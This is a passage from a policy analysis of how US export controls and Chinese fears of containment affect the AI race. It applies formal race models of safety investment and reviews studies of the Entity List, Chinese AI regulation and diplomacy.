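But many influential people outside the top leadership seem to have changed their minds. Gewirtz (2020) found that American coercion on trade and technology from 2018 convinced many former officials and prominent thinkers that depending on the United States was a problem. According to CSET, Chinese technology companies had taken up self-reliance reluctantly until the blacklisting of Huawei produced a new consensus. The Jamestown Foundation reports that after the ZTE sanctions, Xi told an audience that China must "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves", which suggests that not everyone already agreed with him.

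Most of these changes happened between 2018 and 2020. They suggest that Chinese beliefs sometimes responded to American behaviour, but most beliefs could still have hardened by October 2022. CSIS offers some evidence of later change, reporting that the controls helped align Chinese organisations that had not been fully committed to replacing American technology. But those organisations may have been responding to the shortage rather than changing their view of American aims.

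The evidence is also mostly about trust getting worse. It shows that American restrictions could persuade doubtful Chinese elites that the United States was hostile, but not that American restraint could persuade them otherwise. The modest rise in friendly feeling after the May 2025 truce suggests that opinion can improve, but that evidence covers only the public.

Washington also did not give reassurance a fair test after 2022. By CSIS's count, it added an average of 50 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2019 to 2022, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many were added for supplying Russia, but the additions came while American officials were promising a "small yard", meaning controls on only a narrow set of technologies. Even an open-minded Chinese leader could have concluded from this that the aim was containment.

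A strong belief can also look like a fixed one. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 5% chance that American aims are limited, and then sees a concession that is four times as likely if those aims are limited as if they are not. The official should raise the estimate to 17%, which would probably not change Chinese policy. After three such concessions, each providing independent evidence, the estimate should be 77%. An official whose belief was fixed would stay at 5%. A single concession that fails to change policy therefore can't show whether an official's belief is fixed or only strong.

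Chinese leaders could also come to trust a particular limit on US restrictions while still believing that the United States is hostile. They may believe that it will keep selling a certain chip, for example, if they can see that stopping would harm American interests more than continuing. That could change how much China thinks it needs to spend on replacing the chip.

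## When would fear of containment make a country take more risk with AI?

A government that thinks its rival wants to hold it back permanently has more to fear from that rival building superintelligence first. But it may be too far behind to do anything reckless, and the restrictions that frighten it may also give the leading country time to be careful. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how these effects trade off. The models contain no data on the United States or China, so they can show which combinations of fear and technological gap are dangerous, but not which one applies to the two countries.

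### How a lead can buy safety

Several of these models extend the simple race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

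A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, meaning how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win a race that its rival would otherwise win safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this model, a team with an enmity of just over 0.1 would accept a 10% risk.

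Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The lead is in the same units as safety, so if Δ = 0.2, the laggard can catch up by accepting a disaster risk 20 percentage points higher than the leader's.

If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes if

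s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e without losing the race. It has no reason to stop short of that, because winning by a wider margin is worth nothing in this model. So the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, and the risk of disaster is whatever remains.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this derivation uses only the laggard's. A laggard that is more afraid of losing will skip more precautions, and the leader then has to drop some of its own to stay ahead. If American restrictions made Beijing more afraid, an American laboratory in the lead could therefore become less safe.

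The table shows what a restriction might do, starting from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4.

| Effect of the restriction | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Doubles enmity | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Doubles both | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |

A restriction lowers the risk if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. For example, if the risk starts at 50%, a restriction that adds 50% to the lead and 20% to enmity lowers it to 37.5%, while one that adds 20% to the lead and 50% to enmity raises it to 60%. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Once the lead is larger than enmity, the leader is already completely safe, so a little more fear doesn't raise the risk.

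The model does not test the assumption that perceived containment raises enmity (e). The assumption is plausible, because someone who thinks Washington restricts chips to keep China weak may expect the US to use superintelligence for the same purpose. But if Chinese leaders had already concluded this before 2022, their enmity would be high with or without the chip rules, and the rules would change only the lead. The effect on the lead is also uncertain, since a restriction may widen it for a few years and then narrow it if the rival builds a strong chip industry.

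### Laggards that gamble

In the Armstrong model the more capable team always wins, so a larger lead can only help. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give the laggard a chance to win and find that a larger lead does not always help.

Two states start with different levels of technical knowledge, from 1 to 3, and each has some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state can wait or deploy the technology at once. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer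 a disaster.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys early, it causes a disaster with probability d, wins with probability w, and otherwise fails and loses anyway. Waiting costs it e, and deploying costs it d + (1 − d − w)e on average. It deploys if

e > d / (d + w)

For a 10% chance of disaster, this gives the following thresholds.

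| Laggard's chance of winning by deploying early | Enmity above which it gambles |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.83 |
| 0% | Never |

A weak laggard gives up because the gamble offers it almost nothing, but a capable one gambles if it is hostile enough. In the full model, the laggard also has a reason to wait, because it might catch up, and the leader may itself deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

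A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, because a hostile laggard that catches up understands the technology better and can get the same performance at less risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, a close race is more dangerous, because the laggard starts to compete only after it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found some sign of the same desperation among its 338 participants, but only in an exploratory analysis whose significance depended on how the researchers set it up.

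The effect of widening the gap thus depends on how close the rival is to begin with. If China were nearly level with the United States, a restriction that pushed it slightly behind and convinced it that it would never catch up could lead it to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. A restriction that left it no realistic chance of winning would lead it to take less risk. The worst restriction would be one harsh enough to frighten China but too weak to stop it from competing.

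Stafford and colleagues find that most features of the race can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Enmity is the exception, because more of it either makes a disaster more likely or has no effect. This finding applies to the safest equilibrium in each situation, so the actual danger could be greater. States sometimes hold back only if they expect each other to do so, and those that distrust each other may not reach that equilibrium.

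### What each side knows about the other

The formula Δ/e assumes that both teams know exactly how far apart their capabilities are. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know less. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, a range wide enough that a difference in capability can matter more than anything a team gains by cutting safety.

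| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Knowing where they stand is harmful here because teams that discover they are close will cut safety to get ahead. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in both cases where risk exists.

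In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. A team with a performance advantage of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if the measure of decisiveness is 1, 73% if it is 5, and 98% if it is 20. In the limit as the measure approaches infinity, the better performer always wins and the formula Δ/e applies again.

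The main result is that openness can reduce or increase risk. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut corners on safety. In the main example, open information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, cutting safety is less likely to change who wins, so two well-matched states have less reason to do it.

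Early AI research, when nobody knows which approach will work, probably resembles a race with low decisiveness. The final stage of a race towards a system that everyone knows how to build would be more decisive, and a close contest then would be more dangerous. The paper suggests that the atomic bomb followed this course. American, German and Soviet scientists openly published important results on fission while success looked uncertain. As the bomb came within reach, the United States became more secretive and took more risk.

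A state can also take risks because it wrongly believes it is losing. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that when American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They use the case to illustrate their model, in which a state that thinks it is behind takes more risk, but they don't test other explanations. The American build-up continued after 1961, reaching over 1,000 missiles by 1965, which suggests that fear of being behind was not the only motive.

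In the Armstrong model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. In a variant where the loser's tests can cause one too, both states invest less in safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. An American lead would then offer less protection against an accident in a Chinese laboratory, although a restriction that reduced the number of dangerous tests in China could still help.

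Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that can "pace" themselves by advancing no faster than safety research does. Each is willing to pace itself because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. But companies often have internal models that outsiders haven't seen. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development and a company can hide its progress for a year, it can gain a lead worth half a year of full-speed work before its rival finds out and can respond by racing.

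In this model, the chance to hide matters when the danger is moderate. If the danger is low, companies race even when they can see everything, and if it is high enough, they can keep holding back even when detection is slow. The authors think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, export controls could have a harmful side effect, because a country that expects new restrictions whenever it shows progress has a reason to hide what it can do.

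This finding differs from the Armstrong result on information because Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond, so knowledge also lets them punish cheating. Armstrong's teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how far they cut safety.

### When a laggard refuses to pause

In the Armstrong model, a state with maximum enmity considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a catastrophe can be far worse than total defeat. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state that pauses slows down but can still win.

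The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix, assuming that a catastrophe is as much worse than total defeat as total defeat is than victory. It uses the paper's "moderate" level of uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. "Stable" means that neither state could do better by changing its choice alone.

| Capabilities | What the loser keeps | Stable outcomes | Risk of catastrophe |
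|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Nothing | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| Equal | A quarter of the value of winning | Both pause, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| One state ahead by 0.2 | Nothing | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 6.6% |
| One state ahead by 0.2 | A quarter of the value of winning | Both pause | 0% |

Two equal states face a trust dilemma, since each would pause if it could count on the other to pause. Reassurance would let both pause. A lead also removes the dilemma, but only the leader pauses. It is likely to win anyway, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard then races because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 44%.

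With these numbers, if the loser keeps nothing, the lead is safer than equality unless two equal states are more than 56% likely to pause together. This is an argument for export controls between rivals that trust each other as little as the United States and China do.

The outcome is better still in the last row of the table, where the laggard expects to keep a quarter of the value of winning even if it loses. It then has less to gain by racing, so pausing becomes its best choice too. In this model, a lead and a promise of restraint can therefore complement each other, because the lead makes it safer for the leader to be careful and the promise limits what the laggard loses by doing the same. A larger lead requires a more generous promise, and at a lead of 0.5 the laggard would have to expect to keep at least 39% to pause. Without such a promise it would race, but its chance of winning would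 be low enough that the risk of catastrophe would be only about 2%.

Fear of containment could also matter without making defeat any worse. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would prefer to slow down if all their competitors did. Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models companies that each suspect the other will never stop, whatever the danger. In one case, the danger is so high that each company would rather stop if its rival does. If trust is low enough, the companies still race until disaster is certain. If trust is middling, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop rarely race forever.

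A government that thinks American policy aims at permanent dominance may expect the United States never to stop racing. It would then have no reason to pause first, even if it were only modestly hostile. Better monitoring doesn't always solve this problem. If a company can quickly see when its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. But very fast detection makes stopping sustainable again.

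### A longer lead or less enmity?

The best argument for a large lead is that it does not depend on the rival's good faith. Enmity in the Armstrong model never exceeds 1, so a lead of 1 makes the leader completely safe against even the most hostile rival. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the overall risk is often lowest when the laggard has so little chance of winning that it gives up. If Chinese leaders' view of the United States is fixed, Washington may be able to achieve a longer lead but not lower enmity.

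The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. In Armstrong's model, the leader always does so, because it wants to avoid a disaster and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company earns more the further ahead it is, so it may keep racing to protect its profits. It slows down only when safety research is not too far behind. A government that wanted dominance would value its lead in much the same way. Chip controls could therefore make the world safer if the United States had limited aims, but more dangerous if it wanted dominance.

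A lead also has to be large enough to discourage the country that is behind from gambling. In Stafford and colleagues' account, that country is dangerous because it still has a chance of winning. If controls leave China in that position, either tightening or relaxing them could help, but keeping them as they are would be the worst choice.

In these models, partly reducing enmity never increases the risk. Starting from a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, halving enmity removes the risk, as does doubling the lead. Lower enmity also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain and gives a lagging country less reason to gamble, however far behind it is.

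Sharing the winner's gains can reduce the effect of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a pledge by each company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the pledge covers half the prize, and the companies value money given to the chosen causes at 80% of money they keep. An enmity of 0.4 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.22 without the pledge, and with a lead of 0.2 the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10%.

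But the pledge only works if the laggard believes it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company which wins such a prize might gain the power to obstruct legal proceedings and keep the money. It would be even harder to hold a state with superintelligence to a promise. This commitment problem is the main weakness of the case for lower enmity. Leaders cannot choose what their rival believes about them, so lowering enmity is harder than tightening a chip rule, which they can do in a day.

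Small improvements in safety may also lead less hostile states to take more risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid deploying their most powerful technology if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research brings that chance below 17%, they deploy it at every stage of the race, and the overall risk can rise. More hostile states are more likely to be deploying it already, so the same research would make it safer. This is a reason to be careful about offering partial safety research as a friendly gesture, but not a reason to prefer enmity, because the highest risk the states can reach is lower when they are less hostile.

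On these models alone, the case for reducing enmity is more robust than the case for a lead, because it holds whatever the size of the gap, but the case for a lead is easier to act on. The two aims conflict only when a measure that extends the lead also makes the rival more afraid. The safest controls would therefore be those that deny the rival a lot of dangerous capability but give it little reason to infer wider hostility.

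### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single developer, but American companies also race each other, as do Chinese ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but may raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. So even if Beijing felt completely reassured, American laboratories might still put speed ahead of safety to beat one another, and a chip shortage would not necessarily make Chinese laboratories more careful.

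Espionage, which could quickly shrink a lead, is missing too. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Suppose a restriction doubled both the lead and enmity in the earlier example, leaving the risk at 50%. If the laggard then stole enough to halve the lead, enmity would remain high and the risk would rise to 75%.

Domestic politics can also make leaders' interests differ from their country's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that an American government facing an election every four years may choose policies that conflict with the country's long-term interests. A president might tighten controls to look tough even if that raised the danger, or promise restraint that would last only until the next campaign. Chinese leaders also have domestic reasons to exaggerate or play down an American threat. None of these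 models includes these domestic reasons.

The models also hold enmity and aims constant, though both could change before superintelligence arrives. If it is still several years away, China's fear of an American victory depends less on the current administration than on whoever will be in office then.

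## What has fear of containment done to AI development so far?

The race models predict that a country which fears containment may develop AI faster, take less care over safety, or both. Economists' studies of how Chinese companies responded to American export controls provide evidence about speed, but their results conflict. There is much less evidence about safety. A causal link counts as "shown" if researchers have ruled out the main alternative explanations, "plausible" if the evidence fits the link but also fits another explanation, and "untested" if the evidence does not bear on it directly.

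### Companies on the Entity List

Most of the research concerns the Entity List, because the US government adds each company on a known date and economists can compare it with similar companies that stayed off. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), Cao, de Nicola and colleagues identified 182 listed companies in a sample of about 28,000 Chinese firms that patent regularly. They matched those added between 2013 and 2019 to firms in the same sectors that had similar patenting records. After being listed, companies filed fewer patents than their matches, and the gap was wider when the researchers weighted patents by later citations.

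The whole decline in patenting came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without American partners patented as much as before, or more. Patenting also fell less at companies with the largest patent stocks in their industries. The list therefore seems to have hurt research partly by cutting off contact with American inventors, and to have done less harm to companies that could do research without outside help.

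*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary draft from Peking University, reports nearly the opposite. It studies 46 companies that were already trading on China's stock exchanges when the US government put them on the list. Their annual research spending rose by about 195 to 248 million yuan, depending on the method, compared with an average of 684 million over the whole period. Their patent filings also rose. Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit, because the suppliers' shares gained about 3.5% more than expected over the 11 trading days around an announcement, while those of American suppliers lost 2.7%. The draft should be read with some caution, because its abstract says the Chinese suppliers patented more and its results section says they patented less. Other firms in the suppliers' industries did patent more.

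*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looked at finances instead of patents. It found large losses of revenue, assets and staff, but no significant change in solvency, and concluded that the list shrinks companies without usually putting them out of business. However, the study included only companies with at least three years of data after they were listed, so it would miss any that collapsed quickly. It also couldn't detect whether a company had moved its business to a new firm outside the list, which would make the company's losses look worse than they were.

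Three other studies had different results. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found a short-term fall in innovation, which they attribute partly to lower-quality imports. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports a rise in research intensity and attributes it partly to government subsidies and a greater willingness to take risks. Those risks are presumably commercial, so this is not evidence of risky racing.

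### An older rule with a better comparison

The strongest evidence that an embargo can stimulate research comes from a 2007 US rule, unrelated to AI, that tightened licensing of goods that could help China's military. Officials had proposed covering 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

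The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms did more research on both the controlled technologies and other subjects, and the increase grew over several years. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the controlled goods.

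This comparison is better than most because US officials had seriously considered restricting both groups of products. But they chose which products to drop partly by military value and by whether other countries sold them, so the firms that bought the controlled goods may have been in fields that were about to grow anyway. In 2007 China could also still buy most other advanced technology, including the tools it needed to make substitutes, whereas the chip controls cover those tools too.

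| Study | Companies | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Added to the Entity List in 2013–2019 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Liu and colleagues (Peking University) | 46 publicly traded companies on the list | Research spending and patents up |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private companies on the list, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, assets 36%, employment 33% |
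| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on the list, 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending |
| Yu and colleagues | Publicly traded companies, 2010–2017 | Innovation down in the short term |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers on the list | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| Liu and colleagues (2007 rule) | Importers of controlled goods | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |

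### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Research intensity is normally research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise while research spending falls. Suppose a company with revenue of 100 spends 10 on research. It is added to the Entity List, its revenue falls by 58%, and it cuts research spending to 6. Its research intensity rises from 10% to 14%, although it spends 40% less on research. This effect can't explain the Peking University result, which concerns total spending.

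The choice of companies also matters, because publicly traded companies can sell shares to raise money and the government may be quicker to help them. If subsidies paid for some of the extra research, the increase reflects decisions by the Chinese government as well as by the companies. That would make it more relevant to fear of containment, since it is the government's beliefs about American aims that shape national policy.

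Patents are an imperfect guide to capability, because a company might file dozens of patents on a replacement for an American part and still end up with a worse part. Timing explains only part of the conflict. A company loses its supplier at once and may need years to develop a substitute. But in the World Bank study, the fall in high-technology patents became clear only two years after a company joined the list, when we might expect the company to be recovering.

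The most serious problem is that the restrictions may also affect the comparison group. Suppose that after a wave of listings, companies on the list increase their research by 10%, and companies outside it, fearing they will be next, increase theirs by 15%. A study comparing the two groups will find that the list reduced research by about 5%, even though every company in the country is doing more. A belief in containment would probably spread far beyond the companies on the list, so this method tends to cancel out the effect that matters most here.

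The Peking University draft has some evidence of such a wider effect. Liu, Ruan and Zheng identified 491 publicly traded companies that were not on the list but imported the same kinds of American goods as listed companies. These companies had not lost access, yet they also spent more on research and filed more patents. Fear of being listed next would explain this, but so would the chance to take customers from listed rivals, which fits the slight rise in the companies' profitability.

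The studies show that American controls changed how Chinese companies behaved. The controls plausibly raised total research in some industries. No study has tested whether a belief in containment had any effect beyond that of losing suppliers and gaining customers.

### Chips, efficiency and open models

None of these studies measures progress in AI. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have won, because Chinese companies that would have bought Nvidia chips now had a reason to consider Huawei's. But Huawei could make only a small fraction of what Nvidia did, and Chinese developers were short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

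One response was to get more out of each chip. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers gave relatively more attention to methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and adapting them by changing only a few of their parameters. DeepSeek's success was also partly a result of the chips that the first threshold still allowed, since it trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had modified for China to comply with the 2022 rule.

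Another response was to rely more on open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. A foreign government cannot easily cut off a model already on a company's own computers. Jin and colleagues tested whether American policy drove people towards such models by counting "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project, usually made in order to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China, or about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

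Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, which seems right. Comparing the two countries helps rule out worldwide trends, but Chinese companies were also releasing many new models then, and a popular release near a policy event would have a similar effect. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, which makes it hard to attribute later changes in research to the rule alone. Openness also has commercial benefits, since a company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, and outside developers will improve it for free.

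Developers everywhere were finding ways to save computing power. Jin and colleagues cite a finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. American companies with plenty of chips also had good reason to cut costs. The shortage may have made Chinese developers more efficient than they would otherwise have been, but only that extra efficiency counts as an effect of the controls.

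Even a large gain in efficiency might not make up for the missing chips. Suppose the controls leave a Chinese laboratory with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and the shortage leads it to become twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been. It can still do only half as much, and would have to be four times as efficient to make up the difference. If it publishes its methods, American laboratories can also apply them to many more chips.

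China caught up considerably while the controls were in force. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such figures don't prove that the controls failed or backfired, though people often cite them as proof, because China might have caught up even faster with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. How fast is hard to estimate, since there is no similar country without controls to compare it with.

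The controls plausibly pushed Chinese AI towards domestic chips, efficient methods and open models. The claim that they also made Chinese AI advance faster overall is untested. It seems unlikely for the first few years, because chips became scarce immediately and a domestic chip industry takes a long time to build. It is more believable over ten or fifteen years.

### The drive for self-reliance came first

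Beijing had plans for its own chip industry before the controls on advanced chips, and Jin and colleagues find that its support for open models also came before them. A 2015 Chinese government strategy called "Internet Plus" encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and both China and the United States had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls. So the controls did not start China's turn to open models, though they may have sped it up.

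*Why China is going it alone on technology* offers one explanation for why self-reliance became so important to Beijing. It describes an analysis that tracked how newspapers published by various Chinese government bodies discussed science and technology. The analysis concluded that China had plausibly realised how vulnerable it was to one untrustworthy adversary, the United States.

Chinese officials could feel vulnerable without believing that the United States is trying to contain China, since even an official who trusted Washington's present aims might worry about a later president's. If vulnerability was the main motive for China's chip programme, clearer limits on American aims would do little to slow it, because they would not make China's chip supply more secure.

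Liu and Lee (2026) argue in *Strategic Stalemates* that export controls often unintentionally boost China's self-reliance and research. To measure that boost, researchers would need to know what Beijing would have spent on chips if it had continued its pre-2018 plans, which were already growing more ambitious.

### Signs of less careful development

If fear of containment had made Chinese AI less safe, we might expect developers to test their models for less time, regulators to weaken their rules, laboratories to become more secretive, or Beijing to refuse to cooperate on safety. Each change would be stronger evidence if it followed a new American restriction and nothing similar happened in countries that faced no restrictions.

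Testing is the most direct of these and the hardest to observe. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its technical paper contained little about safety. The company described safety tests in the version that *Nature* published that September. A developer in a hurry might behave like this, but so might a young company with few safety staff. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments that covered safety testing, but these don't show what testing the companies actually did. Chinese companies also had hardly any comparable chatbots before October 2022, so there is no good baseline for judging whether testing got shorter.

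China's AI rules became stricter after the controls began. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for supporting AI research and monitoring its risks more closely. However, the rules on AI services are largely about political and social control of what people see, so a government could enforce them strictly while letting its laboratories take great risks with more dangerous systems.

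Regulators softened the 2023 rules before adopting them. The April draft would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Worry about falling behind the United States could explain the change, but so could a weak economy or companies pointing out that no chatbot could meet the original standard.

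The evidence mostly goes against the prediction of greater secrecy. Leading Chinese companies published the weights of powerful models while the controls were getting tighter, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development and sharing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026. A country preparing for an all-out race would have a strong reason to keep its best models to itself. There are some signs of greater caution, however. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI experts against travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information.

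Releasing models openly also carries risks. Jin and colleagues found that modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Safety tests on the original model therefore may not cover its modified versions, and the developer cannot recall a model after publishing it. If the controls led Chinese companies to publish more models, they may have reduced secrecy but increased the risk of misuse.

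Beijing has not generally refused to talk about AI safety either. In November 2023, two weeks after Washington tightened the chip controls, China signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in England. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American restrictions but did not walk out. That July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement and the United States did not. The bilateral dialogue on AI followed in September 2026.

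These commitments require very little of China, so a government that was secretly racing might have made all of them. They are still evidence against the idea that anger about chip restrictions would make even basic contact impossible. No one has tested whether fear of containment has made Chinese developers less careful, and neither the rules nor the diplomacy gives much reason to assume it has.

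### Reminders of decoupling and personal data

One experiment does separate the effect of thinking about American policy from the effect of a chip shortage. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu tested whether reminders of the technology conflict made Chinese internet users more willing to share personal data. They randomly chose some users to read about competition with the United States in AI, or about American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then asked people how willing they were to share their data with private companies, the central government and local government.

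The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies and more likely to see data as important to Chinese AI companies' competitiveness. Men and university graduates were especially likely to change their answers, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a sign that nationalism was responsible. That interpretation is reasonable, but men and graduates differ from other people in many ways, including how much they know about AI.

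Because the researchers assigned the reminders at random, the experiment shows that thinking about the conflict can make people in China more willing to give up a protection for the sake of a national industry. A similar feeling might lead an engineer to skip a safety test or an official to approve a model early, but that is an analogy, since the participants were ordinary users saying what they would do with their own data and were not weighing a risk of disaster against a faster launch. A company with more data might also build a better product without making it any more dangerous.

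The experiment also does not test belief in containment. A reminder that two countries are competing may arouse patriotism even in someone who thinks American aims are quite limited. The trial's public registration, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021), lists planned dates of May to September 2021, over a year before the main chip controls. Telling some participants that the controls had firm limits, and others that they had none, would address the question much more directly, especially if the participants were engineers or safety officials choosing when to release a model.

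### Rivalry as an argument against American rules

In the race models, a leader may also cut precautions to stay ahead. American politicians and companies have argued against regulating AI because of rivalry with China. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race.

At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States might lose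 the race to China.

The evidence shows that rivalry with China has been used as an argument against American safety rules. The argument plausibly weakened those rules, but this has not been shown. The companies that used it would have had commercial reasons to oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry, and many Republicans are sceptical of regulation in general. The argument also failed its biggest test when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. States remained free to regulate AI, and some have since done so.

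This argument is in tension with the hope that export controls will give American laboratories time to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to work on safety. But the lead does not improve safety if officials treat keeping it as a reason to avoid safety rules.

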